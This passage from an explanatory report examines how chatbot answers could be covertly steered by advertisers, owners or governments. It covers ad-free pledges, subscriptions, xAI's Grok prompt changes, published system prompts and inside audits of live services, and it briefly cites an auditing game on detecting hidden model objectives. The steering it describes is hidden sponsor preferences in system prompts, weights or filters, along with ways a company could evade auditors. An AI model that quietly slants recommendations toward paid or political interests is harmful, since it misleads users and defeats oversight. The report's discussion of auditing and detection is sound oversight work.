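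A company can also withdraw a promise openly. Anthropic says it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit its ad-free policy. OpenAI's position on advertising changed quickly. In 2024, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". The company announced an advertising test in January 2026, after internal documents had reportedly projected a loss of $14 billion.

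ChatGPT users can pay to avoid ads. Jason Snyder of the NAI, an advertising industry body, notes that the explanation attached to some ads includes an option to upgrade to an ad-free plan (Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*). Losing a subscriber costs the company more than losing a free user, but subscribers also attract sponsors because they have money to spend. A preference built into a model's weights would affect every plan that used the model. The ad-free option also doesn't protect users who cannot afford a subscription.

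Paying for a chatbot does even less to prevent political influence over its answers. xAI sells subscriptions to Grok, but this did not prevent the prompt changes of 2025. An owner who wants a candidate to win, or who fears a government, still has a motive to influence answers even when users pay.

Subscriptions do not remove a company's interest in its own products either. Anthropic's pledge covers advertisers and third parties, so if a programmer asked Claude which AI coding tool to buy, Claude could favour Anthropic's without breaking the pledge as written. Anthropic also plans for Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users. It promises that users, not advertisers, will initiate these transactions, but does not say whether it might take a commission from the seller. Snyder warns that such arrangements are harder to see than ordinary advertisements, and calls for a "verifiable separation"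 between what a chatbot recommends and what someone has paid for.

### Access for auditors

Verifying that separation requires access to the service. The simplest proposal is to make companies publish their system prompts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation prefer this to the FTC's plan because the prompt already exists, so publishing it would not force a company to describe its own ideology. They cite the study of system prompts by Neumann and colleagues, in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure. The American procurement order already lets sellers meet its neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their system prompts. The groups also suggest standard "model cards", which would list technical facts about a model as nutrition labels do for food. They consider current benchmarks too unreliable to be compulsory.

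A published prompt would expose an instruction to favour sponsored laptops, provided the company published the one it was using. It would not expose a preference in the weights or a filter on the search results. To look for those, an auditor would need to work with the live service. With the company's cooperation, the auditor could:

1. Draw a sample of real questions about laptops from the logs, with personal details removed.
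2. Run them through the service as users receive it.
3. Run them again without the suspected instruction or filter, or with the model as it was before the latest fine-tuning.
4. Compare how often each version recommends the laptop, and check any difference against the company's contracts.

This would provide the baseline that outsiders lack. Detecting a small effect takes thousands of answers, which a large company could produce within minutes. The contracts might also show whether anyone had paid for the difference, which the answers and the weights cannot show.

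European law provides part of this access. Under Article 40 of the DSA, regulators can require the largest services to explain how their algorithms work, and approved researchers can request data to study risks such as those to elections. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms. The NYU Stern center proposes going further by having independent auditors regularly check advertising systems, strictly separating the staff who optimise advertising from those who train the model, and banning paid influence over answers.

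No published audit seems to have used inside access to test a commercial chatbot for paid or political steering. The nearest evidence comes from the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, in which the teams with inside access succeeded, but the company in that experiment wanted an honest test. A company with something to hide could keep a deal out of its records or restore the sponsor's instruction after the auditors left. The DSA also requires the company to pay its auditors, which might influence them.

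| Check | What it reveals | To whom | Who bears the cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | That somebody paid | Users | Host | Deals the host hides |
| No-advertising promise | The company's policy | Everyone | Host, in lost revenue, and subscribers | Secret breaches, politics, the company's own products |
| Published system prompt | Standing instructions | Everyone | Host, at little expense | Weights, filters, planted web pages |
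| Inside audit | Answers with and without a suspected change, and contracts | Approved auditors or regulators | Host | Unrecorded deals, later changes |
| Open weights | The model without the host's additions | Anyone | Developer, in lost sales, and testers, in hardware | The host's prompt and filters, and every closed model |

For a ChatGPT user, an inside audit would be more informative than studying any number of open models, because it would examine the service that gives the answers. But it would require OpenAI's consent or a government order. This is a serious weakness when the government itself is pressing for friendlier answers, because officials are then unlikely to send auditors to look for them. Researchers need no permission to examine a model they have downloaded, but they can examine only that model.
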